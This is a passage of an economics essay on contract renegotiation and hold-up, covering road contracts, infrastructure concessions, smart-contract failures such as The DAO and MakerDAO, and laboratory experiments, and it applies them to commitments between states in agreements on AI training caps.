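Nobody records what haggling and disruption cost, so the economists inferred it from the bids. Experienced contractors expect changes and allow for them in their bids. If a contractor expected an extra dollar of pure profit after winning, competition should push the bid down by a dollar. In a 2007 draft of the same study, Bajari and colleagues reported that for certain kinds of change, an expected extra dollar of payment raised the bid by about two dollars. The analysis had already allowed for ordinary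 project costs, so contractors evidently expected these changes to cost them more than they brought in. They had to rearrange crews and deliveries, and then argue over the bill.

The economists had to rule out a rival explanation, that contractors were exploiting errors in Caltrans's quantity estimates. A contractor who expects a job to need more asphalt than Caltrans estimated can charge more for asphalt and less for sidewalk. In the draft's example, this leaves the total bid unchanged and adds $20,000 to the final payment. The economists estimated this effect separately and found it modest. They also used differences in how freely Caltrans engineers approve extra payments, and the estimated adaptation costs remained large.

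The published estimate is 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid. On a $10 million road, that is $750,000 to $1.4 million, much more than the markups contractors earned from private information or weak competition. Publicly traded firms in the sample reported profit margins below 3%.

This is the cost of changing a contract, which is different from the cost of being unable to change it. Caltrans presumably paid for most of the changes because the alternative was worse, such as a new road on ground that would not hold it. In those cases, a contract that nobody could alter would have cost more than the disruption did. Caltrans might have avoided other changes by surveying the site properly, and an agency that knew it could not change the contract would probably survey more carefully.

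Longer contracts change even more often. In *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004), Guasch examined more than 1,000 concessions that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean granted between 1985 and 2000. A concession lets a private company run a service such as a toll road or a city's water supply. Guasch counted only significant changes that the contract hadn't provided for as renegotiations, which excluded scheduled price reviews.

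| Concessions | Share renegotiated |
|---|---|
| All sectors | 30% |
| All except telecommunications | 41.5% |
| Transport | 55% |
| Water and sanitation | 74% |

The parties had meant most of these contracts to last 15 to 30 years. On average, the first renegotiation came after 2.2 years.

Later counts of renegotiated contracts are higher. *Contract Renegotiation of Transport PPP Projects* (Guasch, Benitez and colleagues, 2014) gives 68% for Latin America as a whole. It also cites studies that found 50% for French highways, 55% for British public-private contracts and 40% for American highways, so weak institutions in poorer countries are not the whole explanation. *Renegotiations* (Engel, Fischer and Galetovic, 2014) reports that in Chile, which has a good reputation for running such projects, the parties had renegotiated 47 of 50 concessions by 2006.

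Some of these renegotiations were opportunistic rather than honest adaptations to surprises. Companies sometimes bid low, win, and ask for better terms once the government can't easily replace them. Mayors sometimes cut water prices before an election, after the company has paid for the pipes. Guasch found fewer renegotiations in energy and telecommunications, where governments usually had other suppliers to turn to, and far fewer when governments had awarded the concession without competitive bidding. That pattern suggests that bargaining power and unrealistic bids led to renegotiation as much as bad luck did. On average, the people who used the services ended up worse off. Rigid terms would have blocked some useful changes and some extortion, but the totals don't show how much of each.

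### The DAO and the Ethereum fork of 2016

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. In the spring of 2016, people paid in about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth around $150 million. In return, they received tokens that let them vote on what the fund should finance. The fund's published terms gave the code priority over any description in ordinary language.

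On 17 June, somebody used a flaw in that code to move about 3.6 million ether, worth $50–60 million, into a separate contract. The programmers had not foreseen this, and the program treated the withdrawals as valid. Most investors called it theft, but some people argued that the published terms permitted it. The investors thought they had agreed to a fund, and a court would probably have started from that understanding.

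No one had the authority to give the money back. Fortune (2016) reported that a group of friendly hackers called Robin Hood tried, in effect, to steal it back and partly succeeded. A waiting period in The DAO's rules kept the taken ether in place for some weeks, so people had time to argue. A week after the theft, Szilágyi (2016) remarked in *DAO Wars* that smart contracts had proved harder to write than expected, and that it took surprisingly long to agree on what to do. Developers first proposed an update to freeze the funds, then abandoned it when researchers found that it would expose the network to attack.

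That left a hard fork, a change to the rules of the blockchain. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) said on 15 July that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor anyone else could make the decision alone, and that the matter could not wait. The foundation would release software that could run with or without the fork. An online poll called Carbonvote, which weighted votes by the voter's ether, would set the default. About 87% of the votes favoured the fork, but the voters held only about one-twentieth of all ether.

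The fork took effect on 20 July. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin reported in his notice *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that it moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's and rescuers' contracts into a recovery contract. Investors could then exchange every 100 DAO tokens for one ether. Roughly 85% of miners, whose computers kept the ledger, followed the new rules.

Nobody had given these people the legal power to cancel a transaction. Each miner was free to refuse, and some did. They carried on with the old ledger, in which the attacker still had the money, and called it Ethereum Classic. Its declaration of independence promised a blockchain free from "censorship, fraud or third party interference". On 26 July Buterin announced that the foundation would put its resources into the forked chain. Everyone who had owned ether before the split now had coins on both chains.

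The rescue worked, but Vatiero thinks it revealed another drawback of smart contracts. A majority that can rewrite the ledger for a good reason can also do so for a selfish one. Vatiero imagines a blockchain on which suppliers rely on automatic fines to keep their customers honest. If customers control enough of the computing power, they can vote to remove the fines, and suppliers who expect that will invest less. In 2016, three groups of miners had 61% of Ethereum's computing power, enough to form a majority. The worry is reasonable, though a group that abused its position would also damage the currency it was paid in.

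### MakerDAO's auctions, March 2020

The DAO's code had a flaw, whereas MakerDAO's rules mostly ran as their designers had written them but were badly suited to the conditions.

MakerDAO lets people lock up ether in a "vault" and borrow DAI, a digital coin meant to stay at one dollar. In March 2020 the ether had to be worth at least one and a half times the loan. If an owner has borrowed 100 DAI against ether worth $150 and the price then drops at all, the program auctions the ether. Bidders should pay about 113 DAI, which covers the loan and a 13% penalty, and the owner should get back the remaining ether, worth around $37.

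On 12 March, as markets fell over the coronavirus, ether dropped to about $88. So many people tried to trade at once that the Ethereum network clogged. The programs that report prices to MakerDAO fell behind. DELab's *Coronavirus and blockchains* notes that owners who wanted to add ether to their vaults couldn't get their transactions through. Many of the automated bidders couldn't either. The auctions went ahead anyway, and some closed with a single bid of zero.

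A zero bid took all $150 of ether in the example. The owner lost the $37 that should have come back, and 100 DAI stayed in circulation with nothing behind them. ForkLog, citing the research firm Whiterabbit, reported 1,462 such auctions. An opinion article on CoinDesk put the losses at $8.325 million. It said that bidders paid practically nothing in more than a third of all liquidations and that the largest vault lost 35,000 ether. Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* found more than $4.5 million of DAI without backing. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) reported that vault owners received up to $2.5 million less than they would have from working auctions. This much smaller figure is compatible with the $8.325 million, since the owners lost their ether but kept the DAI they had borrowed.

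MakerDAO's designers had planned for a price crash, but not for one that also kept bidders away, although bids, price reports and collateral top-ups all depended on the same network. An auctioneer in a saleroom who received a single bid of zero would have stopped the sale. Critics asked why MakerDAO had earlier shortened the minimum time for bids from three days to ten minutes, which left almost no time for a rival bid to get through.

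Unlike in The DAO, some people here had the authority to intervene. Owners of a token called MKR can vote to change the system's settings. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) presents their quick response as a success of decentralized management. They considered a complete emergency shutdown but avoided it. They lengthened the auctions and, according to Modern Consensus, began to accept another currency, USD Coin, as collateral. To cover the shortfall, the program created and sold new MKR, as its rules provided, so existing MKR owners paid by having their holdings diluted.

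None of this returned any ether to the people who had lost it. In September 2020 the MKR owners voted against compensation. They could have paid, but they would have borne the cost themselves, which made them poor judges of the claim. A vault owner with a paper contract could have taken the same complaint to someone with no money at stake.

### Compound's week of waiting, 2021

Compound is another lending program on Ethereum. It rewards users with a token called COMP, whose owners can vote to change the code. At the end of September 2021, an update they had approved took effect and began paying some users far too much, because the code had "greater than" where it needed "greater than or equal to".

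People noticed the mistaken payouts within hours, but nobody could stop them. Robert Leshner, founder of the company that built Compound, said publicly that no administrator could switch off the payouts and that any change had to go through a seven-day process. The delay lets users inspect a change, and leave if they dislike it, before it binds them. The faulty update had gone through the same process without anyone catching the mistake.

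At first, about 280,000 COMP was at risk, worth over $80 million. On 3 October, while the repair was still pending, a routine transfer added roughly 200,000 COMP, worth more than $60 million, to the contract that was making the payments. The voters' repair took effect in the second week of October. The loans and deposits were safe throughout.

Since the code offered no way to recover the tokens, Leshner asked people to return them and keep 10% as a reward. He also warned that anyone who didn't would be reported to the American tax authorities, but withdrew the threat after an outcry, calling it a bone-headed idea. Some users returned their tokens, prompted only by conscience or perhaps by fear of the tax authorities, and others kept them.

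A stop button might have saved most of the money, but it would also have let somebody block payments that users had properly earned, which the delay was meant to prevent.

### Freezes in 2025

By 2025, intervention could be much faster on some blockchains than it had been on Ethereum in 2016. On 22 May, an attacker took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Within hours, Sui's validators, the operators whose computers approve transactions, were refusing to process anything from the attacker's addresses. That froze about $160 million. The attacker had already moved the rest to other blockchains, which Sui's validators didn't control.

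Validators could freeze the money by refusing to process the attacker's transactions, but returning it meant moving it without the attacker's signature. A few days later, the validators and the people who had staked currency with them voted on whether to do this, and about 90% of the stake was in favour. The recovered funds went to a wallet that Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security firm controlled jointly. The process took about a week, compared with nearly five weeks for The DAO, and Sui did not split in two. Critics said that a little over a hundred validators had shown they could confiscate anyone's money. This was accurate, though few people objected to how the validators had used that power.

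After an attack on the exchange Balancer spread to the Berachain blockchain in November 2025, Berachain's validators halted the entire network while developers prepared an emergency update. They recovered about $12.8 million. During the halt, nobody on Berachain could make a payment, including people who had nothing to do with Balancer.

All these rescues were possible because the people running the computers could choose to install different software. The designers of locked AI chips aim to take that choice away from whoever owns the chip. If a ruleset on such chips went as wrong as The DAO did and the approvers could not agree on an update, a majority of operators could not fix it by switching software. A government could only leave the chips idle or try to break the lock.

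### How many smart contracts are really fixed?

Many developers design smart contracts from the start so that the code can be changed later. Michael Fröwis and Rainer Böhme analysed the contracts on Ethereum for *In Code We Trust?* (2017) and found that two in five required users to trust at least one third party, because somebody could alter what the program would do.

*Not so immutable* (2022) examined who can change a smart contract after it is deployed. In a common design, users deal with a permanent front contract that passes their requests to a second program, which an owner can replace. The owner can therefore fix a mistake, stop the service or rewrite the terms. Mehdi Salehi, Jeremy Clark and Mohammad Mannan counted 8,225 upgradeable contracts of this kind after removing duplicates. In about half of them, a single ordinary account could order the upgrade. In about 14%, the order had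 to come from a wallet shared by several people.

The number of upgradeable contracts doesn't show that users want flexibility, because developers choose the design and many users probably never check it. A developer may want the power to upgrade for the user's sake, or simply to keep control. If one person with one password can replace the terms, users have less protection than under an ordinary contract, which both sides must agree to change. Counting contracts also gives a forgotten experiment the same weight as a program that holds billions.

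The largest services are more informative, since people have put a great deal of money into them and their rules are well known. The companies behind the two biggest dollar-backed coins, Tether and USD Coin, can freeze the coins at any address, and do so when the police ask. People hold well over a hundred billion dollars in these coins, so many users evidently accept a company's discretion in return for a coin that holds its value.

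Uniswap, one of the largest exchanges on Ethereum, instead made the core code of its trading contracts impossible to replace, and traders have trusted it with billions of dollars. The contracts swap one token for another by a formula, which is about as close to Sklaroff's simple transaction as a large business gets. Uniswap's developers make improvements by publishing a new version alongside the old one, which works because each trader can switch without waiting for anyone else. Two governments could not update a cap on AI training that way, since neither would want to be bound by the strict version while the other was still using the loose one.

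## How can freedom to renegotiate undermine an agreement?

Caltrans and its contractors often changed their contracts because ground conditions or quantities differed from what they had expected. A party can also ask for new terms when nothing unexpected has happened, because its partner has already spent money that it can't get back.

These situations are hard to tell apart. Holden and Malani (2019), in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, discuss a 1902 federal appeals case. The Alaska Packers' Association hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 each for the season, plus two cents a salmon, and shipped them to its cannery in Alaska. Once there, the men refused to fish unless the $50 became $100. The company agreed, but the two sides later went to court over whether it had to pay. The trial court enforced the new terms, and the appeals court reversed that decision.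 The legal scholar Debora Threedy has since found evidence for both readings. The men may honestly have thought that the company's nets were inadequate, but they had also met other fishermen in Alaska who were earning twice as much.

### One sale under four contracts

The main damage from hold-up, as in Grossman, Hart and Moore's theory, is that it discourages investment. Hoppe and Schmitz show how this happens with a laboratory game in *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?* Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) reused the game's numbers with AI agents as the traders in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, and one of their scenarios serves as an example here.

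A supplier has a seawater treatment unit that is worth 10 to an aquarium (all amounts are in thousands of dollars). The supplier can spend 8 to adapt the unit to the fittings in the aquarium's tank walls, which raises its value to the aquarium to 22. Nobody else would pay anything for it in either form. Adapting the unit therefore produces a joint gain of 4. The aquarium can see whether the supplier has adapted the unit, but no court can verify it, so the two can't write a contract that pays for the adaptation directly. We can work out what each will do by reasoning backwards from the last move, assuming that both care only about their own money.

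Suppose they sign nothing. The aquarium names a price after seeing the unit, and the supplier accepts or refuses. The supplier can't sell the unit to anyone else, so it will accept almost any price, and the aquarium offers practically nothing. The supplier ends up at −8 if it has adapted the unit and at 0 if it hasn't, so it doesn't adapt it.

If a machine carries out the sale at 15 whatever the supplier has done, the aquarium can no longer push the price down. But the supplier gets 15 either way, so it doesn't spend the 8, and the aquarium would pay 15 for a unit worth 10. The aquarium foresees this and refuses to sign. The result is worse than having no contract, since the unit doesn't even change hands.

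An option to buy at 15 works if nobody can renegotiate it. The aquarium inspects the unit and either pays 15 or never gets it. It will pay for an adapted unit, which leaves it with 22 − 15 = 7, but not for an unadapted one, which would leave it with 10 − 15 = −5. The supplier earns 15 − 8 = 7 if it adapts the unit and nothing otherwise, so it adapts the unit.

The same option fails if the aquarium can let it lapse and then name a new price. The aquarium gains 7 by exercising the option on an adapted unit, but 22 by letting it lapse and offering next to nothing, because the supplier will accept, just as it would have with no contract. The supplier expects this, so it doesn't adapt the unit.

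| Contract | Supplier's and aquarium's gains if the supplier adapts | Their gains if it does not | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8 and 22 | 0 and 10 | Supplier does not adapt |
| Automatic sale at 15 | 7 and 7 | 15 and −5 | Aquarium does not sign |
| Option at 15, locked | 7 and 7 | 0 and 0 | Supplier adapts |
| Option at 15, renegotiable | −8 and 22 | 0 and 10 | Supplier does not adapt |

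(This is the theory. Hoppe and Schmitz's human subjects invested more often under the renegotiable option than it predicts.)

The problem remains if the aquarium has less bargaining power. If the two sides split the unit's value evenly, the price is 5 for an unadapted unit and 11 for an adapted one, so the supplier would spend 8 to gain 6. The supplier would need more than two-thirds of the added value to make adapting worthwhile. A renegotiable option can't help, whatever its price. If the option price is above 11, the aquarium lets the option lapse and bargains. If it is below 11, the aquarium buys an adapted unit at that price, and the supplier gets less than it would without a contract.

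A renegotiable option can even be worse than no contract. Suppose the supplier, not the aquarium, sets the final price. With no contract, the supplier adapts the unit, charges 22 and keeps 14, which is more than the 10 it would get for an unadapted unit. With the renegotiable option, the aquarium can always buy the adapted unit at 15, which leaves the supplier only 7. The supplier then earns more by leaving the unit unadapted, waiting for the option to lapse, and charging 10.

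### Which choices to take away

Automatic execution alone does not help the supplier. The machine that sells the unit at 15 works perfectly, and the contract still fails. The locked option succeeds because the aquarium can't come back with a lower offer but can still walk away, which gives the supplier a reason to do the work. Automating the whole deal to make it secure would also remove the aquarium's ability to walk away.

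The locked option also relies on a wasteful threat. If the supplier fails to adapt the unit, it goes unsold, although both would prefer a sale at, say, 5. In the model this never happens, because the threat works. But suppose there is a probability *q* that the aquarium loses a large grant after signing, in which case an adapted unit is worth only 12 to it and an unadapted one still 10. The aquarium won't pay 15 and may not offer less, so the adapted unit goes to waste and the supplier is out 8. Together the two can expect

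14 × (1 − *q*) − 8 × *q* = 14 − 22*q*,

compared with 10 if they have no contract. The locked option is better only if *q* is below 2/11, or about 18%. Holden and Malani give the general rule that parties should lock in their original terms only if they expect hold-up to cost them more than inflexibility.

### When renegotiation does no harm

In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, Hart and Moore (1988) asked whether parties can have both flexibility and investment. They studied how far a built-in mechanism for revising the price could fill a contract's gaps. They found that only a limited range of mechanisms would work, because the parties can always tear up the contract and negotiate a new one. Economists later showed that this range is wide enough for many investments, as long as the investment benefits the party that makes it.

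In a variant of the example, the unit is worth 22 to the aquarium from the start but costs the supplier 12 to make. The supplier can buy a tool for 8 that cuts this cost to zero. The automatic sale at 15 now gives the supplier a reason to buy the tool, because it earns 15 − 12 = 3 without the tool and 15 − 8 = 7 with it. If the aquarium asks for a lower price, the supplier can refuse and still collect 15. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) studied fixed-price contracts backed by the usual court remedies, an order to perform or damages that make up for the lost profit. Such contracts can protect an investment like the tool even if the parties renegotiate later.

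In *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995) give the seller the right to decide whether to deliver, with one payment if it does and another if it doesn't. The court has to be able to verify delivery. Hart and Moore had assumed that when a sale fell through, a court could not tell whether the seller had refused to supply or the buyer had refused to accept. If the court can tell, a simple option contract solves a problem that had seemed to need an elaborate mechanism, and the contract does not need to control how the parties renegotiate.

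The problem is harder when both sides invest and the best quantity to trade depends on how the investments turn out. Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey (1994), in *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information*, accept that the parties will renegotiate but use the original contract to set the rules for doing so. One side can insist on a fallback, the terms that apply if the two fail to agree on new ones. The other side gets all the bargaining power by making a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

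Holden and Malani illustrate this with invented figures for Apple and its phone-glass supplier, Corning. Apple can spend $5 to raise the value of a unit of glass from $32 to $40, and Corning can spend $5 to cut the cost of making it from $16 to $10. Both investments are worthwhile. But if the two will later split the gains evenly, Apple would get back only $4 and Corning only $3. Neither invests, so together they earn $16 instead of $20.

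Under the designed contract, Corning's fallback is to sell five-sixths of a unit for $23.33. (A unit could be a crate of a thousand plates.) Investing would cut Corning's cost of making that amount by five-sixths of $6, or $5, which is exactly what the investment costs. A slightly larger fallback quantity would make investing profitable. Apple wants the whole unit and only has to match what the fallback is worth to Corning, so it offers $25. That price does not depend on how much Apple values the glass, so Apple keeps the full $8 gain from its own investment and is willing to spend the $5. The two are back to earning $20.

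In this simple example, a binding price of $25 for the whole unit would work as well, because trading the whole unit is always best. The more elaborate contract is useful when the parties may want to trade less, or not at all. Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey show that fairly ordinary terms, such as a right to performance and a penalty for delay, can set up the bargaining. A deposit that the other side returns without interest has the same effect as the penalty.

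The parties need good information to choose the fallback. Suppose Corning's investment will actually save $5.50 instead of $6. It is still worth making, but five-sixths of the saving is now $4.58, so Corning won't spend $5. Holden and Malani also cite later work by Aghion, Holden and others, which found that small, honest disagreements about what the glass is worth can bring back underinvestment.

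### When the investment benefits the partner

The supplier that adapts its unit has a harder problem than the supplier that buys a tool. Che and Hausch (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, call an investment "selfish" if it benefits the investor and "cooperative" if it directly benefits the investor's partner. For cooperative investments, they found that if the parties can't commit not to renegotiate, a contract is no better than signing nothing and bargaining after the investment is made.

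In the aquarium example, a supplier that cuts its own costs keeps the saving as long as it can insist on being paid. But if it can insist on 15 for an adapted unit, it can also insist on 15 for an unadapted one, so it gains nothing from the extra work. To reward that work, the payment has to depend on how much the aquarium values the unit, and an aquarium that is free to renegotiate has no reason to reveal that value through its choices.

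This strong result depends on its assumptions. Vercammen found in *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs* that contracts generally regain some value in the same setting under different assumptions about what the buyer and seller know.

The timing of renegotiation also affects how much a contract can achieve. Göller's *Contract, Renegotiation, and Holdup* summarizes a result by Joel Watson about contracts in which the parties announce what they know, such as the scheme with fines in which a seller could challenge a buyer's statement. These contracts can achieve most if the parties can never renegotiate, less if they may renegotiate before making their announcements, and least if they may do so afterwards. Parties unwilling to give up renegotiation entirely would therefore lose less by allowing it only before the announcements.

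### Can code supply the missing commitment?

Ordinary law offers little help to parties who want to rule out renegotiation. Holden and Malani note that American courts do not let parties forbid themselves to modify a contract, and often refuse to enforce a penalty larger than the harm done. Even if a court would enforce the penalty, the parties can agree to drop it. Companies that trade every year may behave well to keep future business, but they lose that incentive when they expect a deal to be their last. Reputation is also a weak restraint, because other companies may be no better than a court at telling hold-up from an honest response to a surprise.

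Holden and Malani therefore imagine a machine that holds a large sum of cash from the party that needs to show commitment. The machine burns the cash if that party breaks its word, or if anyone, including a judge, tries to switch the machine off. They argue that a smart contract is a cheap version of this machine. In the aquarium example, the aquarium would deposit money with a program that destroys the deposit if the aquarium lets the option lapse and then buys the unit anyway. The deposit must be more than 15, because getting an adapted unit for nothing would raise the aquarium's gain from 7 to 22.

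A program can't literally burn money, but it can send the deposit to random accounts and publish the keys, so that whoever uses them first takes the money. The money shouldn't go to the supplier, because that would change the supplier's incentives. If a court orders somebody to compensate the aquarium for its loss, the program can add the same amount to the penalty.

Gans proposes a related scheme of challenges and fines for cheaper goods. An exporter can ship a good product, which costs it $10 and is worth $30 to the buyer, or a worthless one, which costs it $5. The price is $15, and both sides put money in escrow. If the buyer falsely reports a bad product and the seller challenges the report, the buyer pays $16 instead of $15. If the seller challenges a true report, it loses $12 instead of the $6 in compensation it owes for an ordinary return. The buyer therefore has no reason to lie,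 and the seller does best by shipping the good product.

Shipping the better product is a cooperative investment, so this scheme would also fail if the parties could easily renegotiate. Gans replies that the buyer and seller are strangers in different countries who can't afford to go to court, so they couldn't enforce a new deal either. When the stakes are high enough to justify the expense of going to court, Gans doubts that a blockchain could stop the parties from renegotiating.

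### The second contract

A smart contract can penalize only what it can detect, so the aquarium and its supplier could leave their first contract unchanged and sign a second one that undoes it. For example, the aquarium could exercise the option and pay the agreed 15 for the unit, but only after the supplier has promised to sell it a pump worth 20 for 5. The program would record an ordinary sale of the unit.

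If the code really prevents any later sale, the supplier doesn't have to agree to that, because the aquarium would lose 7 by refusing to buy the unit and its threat to refuse isn't credible. But the threat is credible if a sister company of the aquarium can buy the unit next week for almost nothing. The second contract is dangerous mainly because it gives the aquarium another way to get the unit.

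Holden and Malani raise this objection themselves and suggest several answers. The program could impose the penalty if the two companies trade again, but that would also block honest business. It could impose the penalty only if the later price is lower, but that would punish a supplier whose costs had fallen. The companies could also put all their future trade under the same smart contract. In every case, the program would need access to their messages and bank accounts. Holden and Malani admit that some banks don't offer such access and that the program can't follow employees' in-person conversations.

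A larger deposit can make up for imperfect detection. If the program has a chance *s* of detecting the second deal, the deposit has to be more than 15/*s*, or more than 60 if the chance is one in four. But a company may not have that much to deposit, and a larger deposit makes mistakes more expensive. Holden and Malani give the example of an employee who accidentally emails a draft of Apple's final offer. The program can't let Apple take the email back, because Apple could then use the same excuse whenever it wanted to make a second offer.

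Holden and Malani's proposal seems workable for two parties who have few other dealings and make all their payments through accounts the program can read. It is less convincing for Apple and Corning, which have thousands of employees and many other ways to do each other favours. The payments are also less final than Holden and Malani suggest, as Ethereum's users showed in 2016, when enough of them agreed to move The DAO's money.

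### A state that pays first

Agreements about AI can require a state to make large cooperative investments. A state that lets inspectors into its data centres reveals secrets it can't take back, and one that gives up a training project loses months of work and perhaps its best researchers. Suppose the state loses 8 by making such an investment, which raises the value of the agreement to its rival from 10 to 22. The rival has promised something worth 15 in return, such as a supply of advanced chips. Once the inspectors have gone home or the researchers have left, the rival can say that circumstances have changed and offer less. A state that expects this will refuse to go first. It may have another reason to refuse if giving up the project would shift the balance of power.

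A government that is afraid of losing control of its own project gains something by stopping it, whatever the rival does afterwards, so the rival doesn't have to get all of the benefit. If the government values that gain at more than 8, it will stop without any agreement. Otherwise it needs some protection.

That is easier if a machine can verify the sacrifice. Chips can count computations, so a ruleset could trigger the rival's concession automatically once the count shows that a state has kept its training runs below the cap. The two governments wouldn't need an option, because they could tie the reward directly to performance. Hold-up remains a threat for steps that the governments can observe but not prove to a machine, such as answering inspectors' questions frankly.

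Even the locked option is hard to apply to these steps. The aquarium has to pay before it gets the unit, but a rival benefits from an inspection as soon as it takes place, and can then keep what it has learned and give nothing in return. A state can protect itself by holding back part of the benefit. For instance, it might pause a project instead of dismantling it, and keep the team together until the chips arrive. But the rival will give less for a pause that could end next month.

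Locked chips could help by keeping the rival from going back on its promise. Suppose the rival has accepted a cap on its own training runs in exchange for the inspections. If both governments must sign any change to the ruleset, and the old ruleset stays in force when they disagree, the rival can't remove its cap after the inspectors have left. If the ruleset expires every year unless both sign again, the rival can demand new concessions every year. Keeping the old ruleset in force protects the agreement better, but it also keeps the cap in place after it becomes outdated.

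The second contract is a bigger problem for governments than for the aquarium. Two large states also deal with each other over tariffs, loans, visas and arms sales. A rival that can't change the ruleset could threaten to raise tariffs until the other state makes up the difference in another area. The threat might not work, because carrying it out would hurt the rival too, but no program could monitor a whole foreign policy and penalize every such threat. The state that goes first would therefore be safer with a reward that the chips can deliver, such as a cap on the rival's training runs, than with a promise of lower tariffs.

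## Do people and AI agents behave as the theory predicts?

Whether the state that goes first needs a locked reward depends partly on how its rival would treat it without one. The supplier and the aquarium cared only about their own money. But a real buyer might be embarrassed to offer almost nothing for a unit that the supplier had spent 8 adapting, and a real supplier might be angry enough to refuse such an offer, even if refusing meant losing money.

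Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) tested the theory on 960 people, who played buyers and sellers for real money. The amounts were those of the aquarium example, in euros: 8 to adapt the product, which raised its value from 10 to 22, and a contract price of 15. Yao and colleagues, who later had AI agents play the game, list the results for the 236 pairs of people who played under the four contracts from that example:

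| Contract | Pairs that invest, in theory | Pairs that invested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.5% (22 of 53) |
| Automatic sale at 15 | 0% | 23.4% (15 of 64) |
| Option at 15, renegotiable | 0% | 67.2% (43 of 64) |
| Option at 15, locked | 100% | 90.9% (50 of 55) |

The theory predicted behavior well for the locked option and fairly well for the automatic sale. Of the 64 pairs, 46 signed the automatic sale, but only 15 of those 46 sellers then invested. A buyer gained 7 euros if the seller invested and lost 5 otherwise, so buyers who signed lost about one euro on average and would have done better to refuse, as the theory predicts.

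Buyers' ordinary decency can explain why many sellers invested without a contract. Some buyers don't like to take everything, and a seller who expects to meet one may risk the 8 euros.

Economists' standard models of social preferences, in which people care about the other side's payoff as well as their own, predict that sellers will invest equally often with a renegotiable option and with no contract. In both cases the buyer can pay 15 or offer another price, and the same money is at stake. A buyer who cares about the seller's income should therefore pay the same in either case, and sellers should foresee that. Yet the renegotiable option raised investment by 26 percentage points, about half the increase from the locked option, so decency doesn't explain the 67.2%. Hoppe and Schmitz think the contract changed what people felt they were owed.

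### What people feel entitled to

In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Hart and Moore (2008) propose that people judge what they get against what their contract allows. People may feel entitled to the best outcome the contract allows, but not to anything outside it. Someone who gets less than that feels cheated and retaliates by "shading", which means doing the job grudgingly and keeping only to the letter of the contract.

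In the investment game, a seller who has adapted the product and whose contract mentions a price of 15 may find an offer of 1 insulting and reject it. Rejecting it costs the seller 1 and the buyer 21. A buyer who expects a low offer to be rejected will pay more, and a seller who expects the buyer to pay more will invest. The option can't force the buyer to pay 15, but it gives both of them a standard for judging whether an offer is fair.

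The same feelings are a drawback of flexible contracts. If a contract allows any price between 40 and 140, the buyer can adapt the price to events, but a seller who hoped for 100 and gets 50 will be resentful. Fixing a single price reduces resentment but prevents the price from adapting. Unlike the damage in Hart's earlier theory, the damage from resentment can occur even if nobody had anything to invest. Hart and Moore use this trade-off between flexibility and resentment to explain why an employment contract often fixes the wage in advance but lets the employer choose the tasks.

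### Resentment in a Zurich laboratory

In a paper also titled *Contracts as Reference Points*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) tested the theory on 328 students in Zurich. Over 15 rounds, buyers and sellers traded a product worth 140 points to the buyer at normal quality and 100 at low quality. The seller's production cost was 20 points with 80% probability and 80 points otherwise. Both sides learned the cost only after signing, and the contract could not refer to it.

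Each buyer chose between two kinds of contract. A rigid contract fixed one price. A flexible contract set only a lower limit, and the buyer picked any price from there up to 140 once the cost was known. Two sellers then competed for the contract in an auction, which determined the fixed price or the lower limit. After seeing the price, the winning seller chose the quality. Low quality cost the seller 5 points more than normal quality, so its only use was to take 40 points away from the buyer.

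If everyone cared only about money, sellers would never choose low quality, competition would push the price down to 35, and buyers would always want the flexible contract. A rigid price was too low to cover the high cost, so in that case the two couldn't trade and got 10 points each. On these assumptions a buyer could expect 93 points from a flexible contract and 86 from a rigid one. The students did something else:

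| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average price, low cost | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Normal quality, low cost | 94% | 75% |
| Normal quality, high cost | No trade | 70% |
| Buyer's average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average profit | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Sellers delivered low quality more often under flexible contracts, even though those contracts paid them more. When the cost was low and a flexible contract paid close to the minimum, fewer than 60% of sellers delivered normal quality, although almost all of them did so for the same price under a rigid contract. Buyers with flexible contracts had to pay at least 75 to get the quality that buyers with rigid contracts got for about 41. The auction set the price in a rigid contract, but sellers with flexible contracts knew that the buyer could have paid more. Most individual sellers fitted this pattern. Of the 68 in the main experiment,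 27 never delivered low quality and 24 did so only under flexible contracts.

Buyers did better with rigid contracts, but the two sides together did not. The average profits of buyers and sellers added up to about 96 points under either contract. The flexible contract lost value through poor quality and gained about as much by allowing trade when the cost was high. Fehr and colleagues acknowledge that buyers could easily do better with flexible contracts under other parameters, for instance if high costs were more common.

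Another version of the experiment capped the flexible price at 95, the least a buyer had to pay when the cost was high. Buyers in high-cost trades therefore had no choice of price. Normal quality rose from 70% to 95%, although sellers were paid slightly less than before. Most of the resentment about high-cost trades evidently came from discretion that the buyer didn't need.

In another version, a random draw replaced the auction but produced the same range of prices. Under rigid contracts, the share of trades with normal quality fell from 94% to 84%, and these contracts no longer earned buyers more than flexible ones. People seem to accept a low fixed price more readily when a market has set it. This is a reason for caution in applying the result to treaties, because two rival states have no auction to establish a fair cap on AI training. The state that likes the cap less may resent it however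 firmly the terms are fixed.

Later experiments support the basic idea but not every detail. Erlei and Reinhold (2012), in *To Choose or Not to Choose*, repeated the experiment and again found that contracts act as reference points, but shading differed substantially from that in the original. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2014), in *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, let the parties make informal agreements and revise their terms. Contracts still acted as reference points, though informal agreements weakened the tradeoff between rigidity and flexibility. Sometimes a rigid contract that the parties could revise gave them flexibility without the usual resentment.

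### The investment game between AI agents

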